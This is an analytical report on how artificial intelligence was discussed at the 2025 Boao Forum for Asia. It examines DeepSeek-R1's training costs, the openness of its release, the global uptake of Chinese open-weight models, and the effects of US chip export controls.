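# Artificial intelligence at the Boao Forum for Asia, March 2025: the debate after DeepSeek

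## What was the 2025 Boao conference, and why did AI dominate it?

The Boao Forum for Asia is a non-governmental, non-profit organisation that holds a conference every year in Boao, a former fishing town on the southern Chinese island of Hainan. Twenty-nine states initiated it in 2001, and its stated aim is to promote economic integration in Asia. Journalists often call it the "Asian Davos", after the World Economic Forum's yearly meeting in Switzerland. The comparison is fair because heads of government, ministers, central bankers, executives and scholars come to give speeches, sit on panels and meet one another. *Boao Forum for Asia 2025 offers insights for a shared future* (Li, 2025) describes it as a platform for dialogue. Participants don't vote, and panel recommendations don't bind governments or companies.

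The 2025 conference ran from 25 to 28 March. Li counts around 2,000 participants from more than 60 countries and regions, over 50 events, and more than 1,100 journalists. Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, chaired the Forum. Xinhua reported in *Boao Forum for Asia Annual Conference 2025 opens in Hainan* (2025) that the prime minister of Laos, the head of Bangladesh's interim government and the chief executive of a Saudi petrochemicals company spoke at the opening.

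The theme was "Asia in the Changing World: Towards a Shared Future". Zhang Jun, the Forum's secretary general, had announced it on 8 January together with four subject areas, which Xinhua, China's state news agency, listed in *Boao Forum for Asia to convene 2025 conference on March 25-28* (2025):

- building trust and cooperation in a fast-changing world
- rebalancing globalisation so that more people gain from it
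- speeding up work on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals
- strengthening the application and governance of AI, for "innovation-driven development"

DeepSeek changed what delegates said about AI at Boao, but AI was already on the agenda. The Chinese company released its model R1 on 20 January, twelve days after Zhang's announcement, when AI already had its quarter of the programme. Peng (2025), in *What to expect from the 2025 Boao Forum for Asia Annual Conference*, suggests that R1 brought a new emphasis on open-source collaboration to the agenda, and points to sessions on the digital divide, cross-border data flows and balancing AI innovation with governance. But Zhang had already announced discussions of the digital divide and AI governance. By Peng's own account, AI also "rang through almost every BFA panel" in 2024, when attention was on OpenAI's GPT-4.

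### DeepSeek-R1

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Fortune's *Liang Wenfeng* (2025). DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. The steps help most with mathematics and programming, but they add processing time to every question. OpenAI had shown the approach a few months earlier with its o1 model, but customers could use o1 only through OpenAI's own service.

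DeepSeek put R1's weights online, making it an *open-weight* model. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it. Most speakers at Boao said "open source", but in the strict sense that also requires releasing the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the model.

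The combination of quality and price surprised people. *Boao Forum discusses how countries and enterprises should approach AI* (Beijing Review, 2025) reports that R1 rivalled the leading American chatbots on several benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, though how small a fraction is a separate question. Until then, many investors had assumed that the best models would need ever more compute, meaning the chips and processing time used to train or run a model. China was supposed to be short of compute because US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to Chinese buyers. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, on Fidelity's site, recounts that DeepSeek's free assistant set off a worldwide fall in technology shares within about a week of its launch.

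The organisers had already adopted the term "DeepSeek moment" by the time the delegates arrived. It was among the 28 buzzwords in the Forum's official conference journal, along with "Inclusive AI" and "Trump 2.0", according to *AI & innovation a panacea against uncertainty* (Prasad, 2025), a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN. The journal also carried a survey of nearly 100 of the Forum's member and partner companies. Asked which industries investors in Asia would favour in 2025, 85.19 percent chose AI, big data and the internet of things, while 39.51 percent chose green energy and the same share chose semiconductors and high-tech manufacturing. Only 16.05 percent counted AI's effect on the labour market among the year's major economic risks, while around 80 percent named trade and geopolitics. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 81 companies, of which 69 would have chosen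 AI and 13 would have worried about jobs, so the decimals suggest more precision than the survey had. Because the companies had all chosen to join or support the Forum, the survey is useful evidence of what its participants thought but weak evidence about Asian business in general.

US trade policy was another reason to talk about AI. In the same week, the US government added dozens of Chinese organisations to its export restrictions, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as Cheng (2025) reported in *AI advances not domain of single player*. It put them on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of organisations to which nobody may export controlled goods without a licence.

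### Sessions and speakers

At least two panels, both on 26 March, had AI in their titles. Two other sessions dealt with digital connectivity and the digital divide (the gap between people or countries that can use digital technology and those that cannot), and AI appears in press reports of both.

| Date | Session | Reported speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | "Enhancing Digital Capacity Building & Bridging Digital Divide" | Esko Aho, former prime minister of Finland; Svay Nakry, Cambodian commerce ministry; Sajjad Ahadzadeh, Iran's Center for Progress and Development |
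| 26 March | "AI: How to Advance Application and Governance in Balance?" | Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University; Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences; Esko Aho; Lu Jinghui, vivo |
| 26 March | "Shaping Core Competitiveness in AI Applications" | Guo Yike, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| 26 March | Discussion of digital connectivity (title not reported) | Zhao Fengtao, China International Development Cooperation Agency; press reports also quote Dong Junfeng, China UnionPay, and Mohd Faiz Abdullah, a Malaysian think-tank chairman |

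The first line-up comes from CGTN's *Bridging the digital divide* (2025) and the second from Huanqiu's *博鳌关键词之“AI治理”* (2025), a Chinese-language report on the governance panel. *在博鳌,透过四大关键词解读“亚洲力量”* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a Global Times article, places Guo on the competitiveness panel, and China Daily (2025) covered the connectivity discussion. Xinhua's *Boao forum sends reassuring message to unstable, uncertain world* (2025) gives the governance panel a slightly different English name, "AI: How to Strike a Balance between Application and Governance".

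The table may not include every AI session. Tropical Hainan's *Boao Forum for Asia 2025 Annual Conference Agenda (Summary)* lists none, although both AI panels took place, so it can't be used to check for others. The evidence for 27 March is a little better. The panels in Xinhua's *Panel discussions held during Boao Forum for Asia* (2025) covered the South China Sea, financial stability, development goals, ageing, energy and US foreign policy, but not AI.

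The Chinese speakers who talked about AI had very different standing. Ding Xuexiang, the most senior serving official among them, was a vice premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. Zhao Fengtao was also in office, but at a much lower rank.

Jiang Xiaojuan and Zhu Min were former officials, so they knew government thinking but didn't speak for the government. Jiang, now a professor, had been a deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhu had been a deputy head of the International Monetary Fund.

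Zhang Yaqin and Zeng Yi attended as scientists. Zhang runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and Zeng, a researcher at the Academy's Institute of Automation, also belonged to the UN's advisory body on AI. Zhang proposed "red lines" for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. The red lines would be behaviours forbidden outright, whatever their benefits.

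The company representatives were Shen Dou of the search company Baidu, Yuan Hui of the AI firm Xiao-i, and three executives of the phone maker vivo: Hu Baishan, Shi Yujian and Lu Jinghui. They had products to promote as well as views on AI. Hu, for instance, used a panel to describe a vivo feature that lets people with impaired sight control their devices and write by voice.

DeepSeek was widely discussed at the forum, but accounts by Xinhua, CGTN, China Daily, Beijing Review and Huanqiu mention no speakers from the company. It apparently sent no one, though this can't be confirmed because no full list of participants is public. Its absence would fit the low profile of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who has rarely appeared in public since a televised meeting with President Xi Jinping in February 2025, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the South Korean outlet Digital Today.

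Much of that discussion also happened away from the AI panels. Zhu Min sat on the financial stability panel, and his reported remarks on DeepSeek come from a television programme. The American economist Jeffrey Sachs spoke on panels about trust between countries and US foreign policy, and discussed DeepSeek in an interview with China Daily. Pakistan's finance minister, Muhammad Aurangzeb, also praised the company in interviews. In an interview, a reporter picks the questions and there is no opponent to respond, so these remarks are weaker evidence of a debate than an exchange between panellists would be.

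### The vice premier's keynote

Ding spoke at the opening plenary on 27 March, and the Foreign Ministry published the full text. *Working Together to Meet Global Challenges And Build a Shared Asian Home* (Ding, 2025) is mostly about trade, regional trust and Chinese growth, and mentions AI three times. In the third of four proposals to Asian governments, Ding said that Asia was "moving steadily to the forefront of the world" in AI, big data and new energy, and called on countries to "promote the sharing of technological achievements". Later, discussing the Chinese economy, he cited the latest humanoid robots and large AI models as successes, and listed AI among the sectors that would thrive, along with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft. In the same passage, he promised faster progress towards "greater self-reliance and strength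 in sophisticated science and technology".

Sharing and self-reliance can be compatible, because a country can give away finished models and still want to stop depending on foreigners for the chips that produce them. A government that expects further American restrictions has reasons to do both, though Ding did not explain this.

He also did not mention DeepSeek or export controls, and his only criticism of trade restrictions was a general call to oppose "trade and investment protectionism". He did not discuss AI safety either; when he spoke of security, he meant relations between states. These omissions may not mean much, since an opening address to foreign leaders is not where one expects a position on model safety, and China Daily noted that another vice premier had held video talks with the US trade representative the day before. Still, the Forum had made AI "application and governance"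 one of its four subjects, and its most powerful speaker discussed only application. The sharper statements about open models, chips and red lines all came from people who could not make commitments for the Chinese government.

### Two accounts of the mood

State media reports gave rather different impressions. Beijing Review saw a "major change in tone" since 2024, from enthusiasm about the opportunities to "a more solemn focus on addressing the many risks". State television was more excited. In the transcript that Huanqiu reposted as *三个变化、两个不变 从博鳌窗口看亚洲未来确定性* (2025), the reporter says that nearly everyone was discussing or using DeepSeek and that it came up in almost every forum and dialogue. Many foreign guests had Chinese models on their phones. Michele Geraci, a former Italian deputy minister, told the programme that he used DeepSeek every day and was training it for his finance courses.

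Both accounts can be true, since people can worry on stage and show each other their phones in the corridor, but each needs qualifying. The risks in Beijing Review's article are mostly about who gains from AI, not about AI systems escaping human control. Guo Yike argued on 26 March that AI lets people do things they lack the skills for, but that the ability to exploit it depends on a country's wealth and schooling, so the gap between countries may widen. He thought this might be more urgent than global warming, because the next leap in AI "may arrive at any moment". Amakobe Sande of UNICEF said that nine in ten girls and young women in the region's low-income communities lack internet access. Only one speaker in the article, Youngsuk Chi of the information company RELX, raised the lack of any global mechanism to control how far AI develops.

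Without transcripts, nobody can check the claim that DeepSeek came up in almost every session. Peng wrote nearly the same thing about AI in 2024, so it may simply be how reporters describe a popular topic at Boao. The television programme ranked free trade first among the year's changes and AI second, in a week when President Trump announced a 25 percent tariff on imported cars. It is fair to say that AI dominated the conversation, though tariffs competed with it throughout. "Dominate" is too strong for AI's place on the forum's schedule, which had more than 50 events but, as far as the record goes, only two panels with AI in the title.

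### The limits of the record

Almost everything public about these sessions comes from Chinese state or party media. Their reporters were there, and there is no particular reason to think they invented quotations, but they chose what to report. For example, nobody defends the US export controls in the coverage by China Daily, Beijing Review and Huanqiu, although Carlos Gutierrez, a former US commerce secretary, sat on the panel about American foreign policy. Perhaps nobody at Boao defended the controls, or someone did and the reporters left it out.

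Ding's speech was published in full, but most other speakers are quoted in only one or two sentences, often without context. Beijing Review quotes Shen Dou "at the conference" and Hu Baishan "at a panel discussion", without naming a session. Cheng attributes the idea of AI as a utility like water or electricity to "a group of participants". Agreement between outlets is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because Huanqiu is the Global Times's website and government sites republish Xinhua's articles.

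*Asia's AI awakening* (2025) is the source for Yuan Hui's remarks that week and for Aurangzeb calling DeepSeek a "game changer". It was published by the Uzbek outlet Daryo, but it is not an outsider's account, because Lily Lyu, who wrote it, is a CGTN anchor who was moderating at the Forum. She interviewed both men herself, which counts in the article's favour. However, she discloses at the end that she completed it with AI assistance, and without the recordings it is hard to know how closely its polished quotes match what the men said.

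## What did speakers claim about open models and cheaper computing, and were they right?

Speakers who praised DeepSeek at Boao made three separate claims. Some thought that giving models away would break a few large firms' hold on AI. Others said that DeepSeek had made AI cheaper and reduced the need for Nvidia's chips, or that Asian countries could now build on Chinese models.

Jeffrey Sachs said on 26 March that China was "becoming the basis of worldwide open-source AI", according to *Columbia University Professor Jeffrey Sachs at BFA* (Dai and Huang, 2025), which also paraphrases him as saying that the industry no longer lay solely in the hands of companies like Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. In Prensa Latina's *U.S. economist points to AI progress in China during Boao Forum* (2025), he also calls such technologies "non-rival goods", economists' term for things one person can use without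 leaving less for others. Danny Quah, dean of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, told Beijing Review that "a small tribe of privileged tech giants" no longer monopolised AI. Jiang Xiaojuan said that DeepSeek was breaking monopolies and that market forces would resolve "these challenges", though Cheng does not explain which challenges she meant.

Michele Geraci told state television that DeepSeek was faster and cheaper and did not need all of Nvidia's big hardware. Yuan Hui told the CGTN anchor Lily Lyu that DeepSeek's savings were "dismantling the economic barriers to AI adoption", according to her article for Daryo. On the governance panel, Zhang Yaqin praised DeepSeek's open-source approach and efficient use of resources, Huanqiu reported.

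In the television transcript on Huanqiu, Zhu Min says that Asian countries are all considering how to develop their own software on top of DeepSeek, and that they will surely do so in cooperation with China. Muhammad Aurangzeb's reported remarks offer little support for this. Lyu quotes only the phrase "game changer" from him and paraphrases him as saying that developing countries need to build AI skills. Neither is a plan for Pakistan to use Chinese models.

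Of all these remarks, only Zhang's definitely comes from a panel.

### What R1 cost to train

DeepSeek made R1 in two steps. It first trained V3, a general language model, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It then turned the base version of V3 into a reasoning model, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming or logic. Software checked the answers, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the 16. Epoch AI, a research group, found that public discussion of R1 often confused the two steps. The confusion matters because training V3 accounted for nearly all of the cost.

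DeepSeek measures the work in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and DeepSeek assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour for an Nvidia H800. These figures come from its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the later version of its R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
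| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, the trial version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 stage total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| **Both** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The V3 figures were public three months before Boao, but the $294,000 figure for R1 did not appear until September 2025, in the journal Nature. CTV News reported that it was DeepSeek's first estimate of R1's training cost. The figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the roughly $6 million for V3. A subheading in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives $300,000 as the cost of making the model, although the article itself adds the V3 amount.

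DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours for training V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates about 2.5 million, using general formulas that relate a model's size and amount of training text to the computation it needs. Its dollar estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computation, so the hours are a better basis for comparison than the price.

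By that measure the saving was large. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better but took 30.84 million hours to train on superior chips, 11 times as many as V3. Much of the difference probably comes from V3's *mixture-of-experts* design, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion at a time, while Llama uses all 405 billion, also about 11 times as many. The two ratios match partly by luck, since the chips differed and DeepSeek also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Zhang was right about the efficient use of resources.

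The sum covers almost nothing but chip time on the final runs. DeepSeek says in the V3 report that it excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", which are trial runs that change or remove one component to see what it contributes. Any failed attempts before the final runs would also be excluded. The sum also leaves out salaries, the cost of obtaining data, and preparatory tests for R1 on a smaller model and older chips.

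DeepSeek also had to obtain a cluster of 2,048 H800s, on which training V3 would have taken about 57 days. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put the company's hardware spending over its history at well above $500 million. It added that one of V3's main innovations, a way of compressing what the model keeps in memory, took a team several months to develop. The $500 million is an outsider's estimate and covers other models too, so it can't simply replace the $5.87 million, which is what the final runs would cost somebody who already had the training method, the data and a cluster to rent. A country that wanted to build its own DeepSeek would face a cost much closer to $500 million.

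A more hostile explanation for the low cost was that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and so gained some abilities that OpenAI had paid to develop. DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, although V3's web data would have contained some AI-written text. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, could not be completely sure of this, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the method could work without copying.

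### Running costs and the demand for chips

Training is a one-off cost, while running a model costs something every time it answers. For a popular service the second can soon exceed the first, and reasoning models make this worse because they write so much before they answer. The mathematics examples that DeepSeek used to tune R1 average 6,094 tokens each. At launch, DeepSeek (2025) charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, so an answer of that length cost a customer about 1.3 cents. A million of them a day would come to $13,300, and after about 440 days the bill would pass the $5.87 million in the table. (A price isn't quite a cost, because a company can sell at a profit or a loss. But rival firms can also host an open model, which makes it hard for anyone to charge much more than it costs to run.)

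Geraci's point about Nvidia is wrong for training, since every hour of computing in the table used an Nvidia chip. It is partly right for running the models. The full R1 uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but all of them have to be in memory, and at one byte each they would fill more than eight H800s. However, DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, and the smallest can run on an ordinary laptop. Someone preparing finance courses, as Geraci was, may well not need large hardware.

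He went further in an interview with Global Times (2025), where he spoke of a revolution that "makes the hardware cheaper". DeepSeek reduced the number of chip-hours per task, not the price of a chip, and that can raise or lower total demand for computing. Suppose the compute and price per answer both fall tenfold. If people then ask for five times as many answers, total compute halves, but if they ask for twenty times as many, it doubles. Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that coal use had grown as steam engines became more efficient.

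Developers can also spend their savings on bigger models, and the V3 report presents its efficiencies as a way to "further scale up the model size". Usage has grown enormously since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. Falling prices are surely not the only reason for the growth, because the models also got much better, but nothing here supports the idea that efficient models reduce the world's need for compute.

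### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source" in its launch notice. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter test for AI, which covers code and information about the training data as well as the model itself. Developers may keep data private if they can't share it, but they must describe it completely enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

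| Component | What DeepSeek released with R1 |
|---|---|
| Weights | All of them, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model |
| Training code | None |
| Training data | No datasets; for V3, little more than the total size and the main languages |
| Method | A technical paper, with many of the settings in its later version |

R1 therefore fails the test. An Open Source Initiative analyst confirmed this within days of the release, according to Open Data Initiative's *If DeepSeek wants to be a real disruptor* (2025). OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a European catalogue that grades the openness of AI models, likewise found no training code and no documentation of the data. The second finding is slightly overstated, because the later version of DeepSeek's paper breaks down some 800,000 tuning examples by subject, though that is still far from enough to rebuild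 the model. Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to work out the missing parts of the recipe, Fortune (2025) reported.

The strict definition doesn't matter much for most of what Sachs and Quah had in mind. A company that wants to run R1 on its own machines, or adapt it to its own documents, needs the weights and a permissive licence, and it has both. DeepSeek also can't recall the copies, which is good for users but less good for anyone worried about misuse. The missing data matters to people who want to know what shaped the model's answers, or who would have to build a successor if DeepSeek stopped releasing models.

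The argument about monopoly has two problems, though. First, Sachs's list of tech giants included Meta, which had been giving away the weights of its Llama models before DeepSeek became famous. Open release was not new in January 2025, and R1 mainly added reasoning ability close to that of the best closed models. Second, only the weights are non-rival. A chip answering one person's question has less time for everyone else's, so a few companies can still control the machines that run free models.

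### Building on someone else's model

Zhu Min's claim is the easiest to support, at least on cost. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the computing time used to train several national and regional models. Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million GPU-hours to train from scratch. A version of SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, is the same size, but its developers started from Llama and needed only 76,160 GPU-hours, nearly 80 times less, although the chips were not identical. A smaller SEA-LION, based on Google's open Gemma model, took 1,350 GPU-hours, or about a week on eight chips, which many universities could afford.

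Both of those SEA-LION models were built on American models, however, so they show that Asian developers can build on open weights, but not that the weights have to be Chinese. Zhu was also too quick to assume cooperation with China. R1's licence allows a developer in Jakarta or Karachi to download the model, adapt it and sell the result without contacting DeepSeek. This arguably makes Chinese models more attractive to governments that are wary of dependence, and it gives China less influence over them than Zhu suggested.

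### The people who can't use it

The best objection to this optimism is the paradox Guo Yike described at Boao, that AI levels differences in skill but rewards countries that already have money and good schools. The paradox applies to open models because free weights remove only one cost. Countries still have to pay for electricity, chips, internet connections and people who know how to use the models.

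Beijing Review illustrated the problem with figures from a World Economic Forum report of September 2024. Mobile networks cover 92 percent of the world, yet more than 2.5 billion people, about a third of the population, don't have mobile internet access. If the 92 percent refers to population, around 650 million people have no coverage. The other 1.9 billion or so have coverage but can't or don't use it, presumably because of things like the price of a phone, illiteracy or a lack of content in their language. Cheaper models might help with language, but they wouldn't make phones more affordable.

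Ian Goldin, an Oxford professor of globalisation and development, told Beijing Review that AI was very likely to increase inequality over the next five to ten years, both between regions and between groups of people, as machines gradually took over repetitive jobs. Wider access to AI would not solve this problem, and if Goldin is right about the jobs, cheap open models could speed up the process because more employers could afford to replace workers. The magazine gives no numbers or modelling to support his forecast, and much of the period it covers is still to come.

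### How far Chinese open models had spread by late 2026

R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2025, more than any other open-weight model there. By November 2026 the total for Chinese open models had passed 10 billion, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen series accounted for over 4 billion of those downloads, and developers had built more than 330,000 derivative models from it. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems can fetch the same file many times, and the totals come from state media and Alibaba. But adoption would still be substantial even if the totals greatly overstate it.

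Xinhua's examples fit Zhu's prediction to varying degrees. A non-profit group in Uganda used Qwen to build a model covering 68 African languages, which matches what he described, though on another continent. Xinhua also lists Pakistan among eight countries that have deployed Mazu, a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. Here Pakistan is using a Chinese product, and it would need to do more than that to develop the AI skills Aurangzeb hoped for at home.

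R1 may have mattered less than people at Boao believed. Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but they consider two later Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion. If customers can get similar work done for much less, closed developers will struggle to keep their prices up. Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggested in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to China's cheaper open-weight models.

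Jiang's prediction of vigorous competition has held up well. Sachs and Quah's picture of an industry open to everyone has held up less well, because most of the new competitors are well-funded companies. If Xinhua's figures are comparable, the tech giant Alibaba alone accounts for about 40 percent of the downloads.

The best closed models are still ahead, but estimates of the gap vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models take to reach scores that closed ones reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gave a similar figure, about four months, and found the Chinese models far cheaper to use. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference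 in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The lag in days is more informative than a percentage, because a small difference in score can hide a large difference in the hardest work. Even the lag covers only models that companies have released.

A gap of three or four months is small enough for many purposes, though perhaps not for a customer who needs the best available model for programming or research. The gap may not keep shrinking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind, citing US export controls, the state of China's chip technology and a crackdown on training models with rivals' outputs.

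## Did speakers have good grounds for saying that US export controls would backfire?

On 25 March 2025, the day the Boao conference opened, the US Commerce Department added 80 organisations to the Entity List. Only 12 were there for work on AI, AI chips and supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). Most of the others had alleged links to Chinese military modernisation or to nuclear activities outside international safeguards. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reported that more than 50 of the 80 were based in China.

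The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) names the 12 and gives the reasons for listing them.

| Organisations | Stated reason | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology | Developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes" | Presumption of denial |
| Inspur (Beijing) Electronic Information Industry; Inspur Electronic Information Industry; Inspur Electronic Information (Hong Kong); Inspur (HK) Electronics; Inspur Software; Inspur Taiwan | Contributing to supercomputers for military use | Policy of denial |
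| Henan Dingxin Information Industry; Nettrix Information Industry; Suma Technology; Suma-USI Electronics | Involvement in China's fastest supercomputers, and manufacturing for Sugon, a server maker listed in 2019 | Policy of denial |

The US added six subsidiaries of Inspur Group to its Entity List. China Daily reported that the group itself had been added, but it had been listed since March 2023. A listing then covered only the companies it named, so their subsidiaries could often keep buying. Sinocism (2025), a newsletter on Chinese politics, treated the addition of Suma and Nettrix as a late fix for known loopholes. Much of what people at Boao saw as a new attack therefore closed gaps in existing controls.

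The Academy, a new target, told China Daily that the decision contradicted the spirit of scientific innovation and global cooperation, and said in a public statement that the listing was "without any factual basis". A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on additions by majority vote, and the law did not require public consultation first. The published rule gives no evidence for the claim about defence work, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

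### What the controls covered

The Entity List restricts sales to named organisations. In October 2022 the US also introduced rules restricting sales to China as a whole, which it then tightened several times. By March 2025 these rules covered the most powerful AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory that supplies them with data, and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Nvidia had designed the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, to stay within the 2022 limits, but the US banned its sale to China in October 2023. Chinese companies could still buy a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, and rent banned chips in data centres abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but it was not yet in force when delegates met at Boao.

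### What the speakers said

Zheng Yongnian, who heads the public policy school at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, called the listings "unwise", Cheng reported. He argued that sanctions had "paradoxically" led China to invest more and to innovate at home. He said the US might rely on original Chinese innovations in certain sectors within 10 to 15 years if Chinese AI kept developing at its current pace. Carl Fey, a professor of strategy at BI Norwegian Business School, expected China to suffer in the short term but then build a stronger technological base.

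Zeng Yi, by contrast, said that the future of AI would depend on nearly 200 countries and regions, not a handful, and that the world had room for both the US and China to develop it. *Spotlight on AI as future game changer* (Cheng, 2025) places his remark in a panel discussion but gives no setting for the other two. Zeng was talking about who gets a say in AI, not predicting that controls would backfire. On chips at least, the US still has far more say than most countries.

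Zheng and Fey's argument needs four things to happen:

1. Companies that can't buy the best American chips buy Chinese ones, which makes Chinese chips a better business.
2. Chinese firms and the government invest more in them.
3. Chinese firms catch up.
4. The controls stop holding China back, and American firms have lost a market.

Export controls protect Chinese chipmakers by keeping Nvidia out of the Chinese market, much as a very high tariff would. But another Boao speaker, Jeffrey Sachs, argued that protection weakens an industry. He told the panel on US foreign policy that President Trump's car tariffs would make American carmakers "permanently uncompetitive", Global Times reported. Both arguments can be right, because protected firms may still have to compete with each other, and several Chinese companies now make AI chips. Shutting out a competitor doesn't guarantee progress, though,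 so the third item on the list needs its own evidence.

### More demand and more investment

Demand for Chinese chips has grown a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. DeepSeek now serves its V4.1 Flash model partly on Ascend 950 hardware, which handles "substantial production traffic", according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, half of all requests got the first piece of an answer within 277 milliseconds, although most of the input was already cached. This evidence is about running a model, which is easier to move to new chips than training one.

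In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a trade between DeepSeek, which "cannot buy the compute it needs", and Huawei, which needed a leading AI developer to show what its chips could do. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek's engineers would be unlikely to put so much work into Huawei's Ascend chips if they could order as many Nvidia chips as they liked.

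The evidence on investment also supports the speakers, but it is less certain that the controls caused the investment. Ding had called for self-reliance at Boao, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software. In Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read this as a direct response to US policy and the fear of falling behind. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the message had changed from earlier ones. China had set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, long before the controls.

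Still, American restrictions probably changed companies' attitudes. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), a Chinese news article, many Chinese technology firms first understood in concrete terms that a chip or an operating system could suddenly become a barrier they couldn't get around when the US put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Zheng was right that sanctions had encouraged investment, though nobody has shown how much of it would have happened anyway.

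### Have Chinese chips caught up?

They haven't. Epoch AI compares total output in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.

| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit operations per second, flagship chip | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
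| Memory bandwidth, flagship chip | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much less powerful, so their total computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, with Huawei's Ascend chip having half as much as Nvidia's. If the Ascend also costs half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters when a model is generating answers, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model from memory. This helps explain why DeepSeek can use Ascend chips for this work. Nvidia's better software probably makes the real gap wider than these figures.

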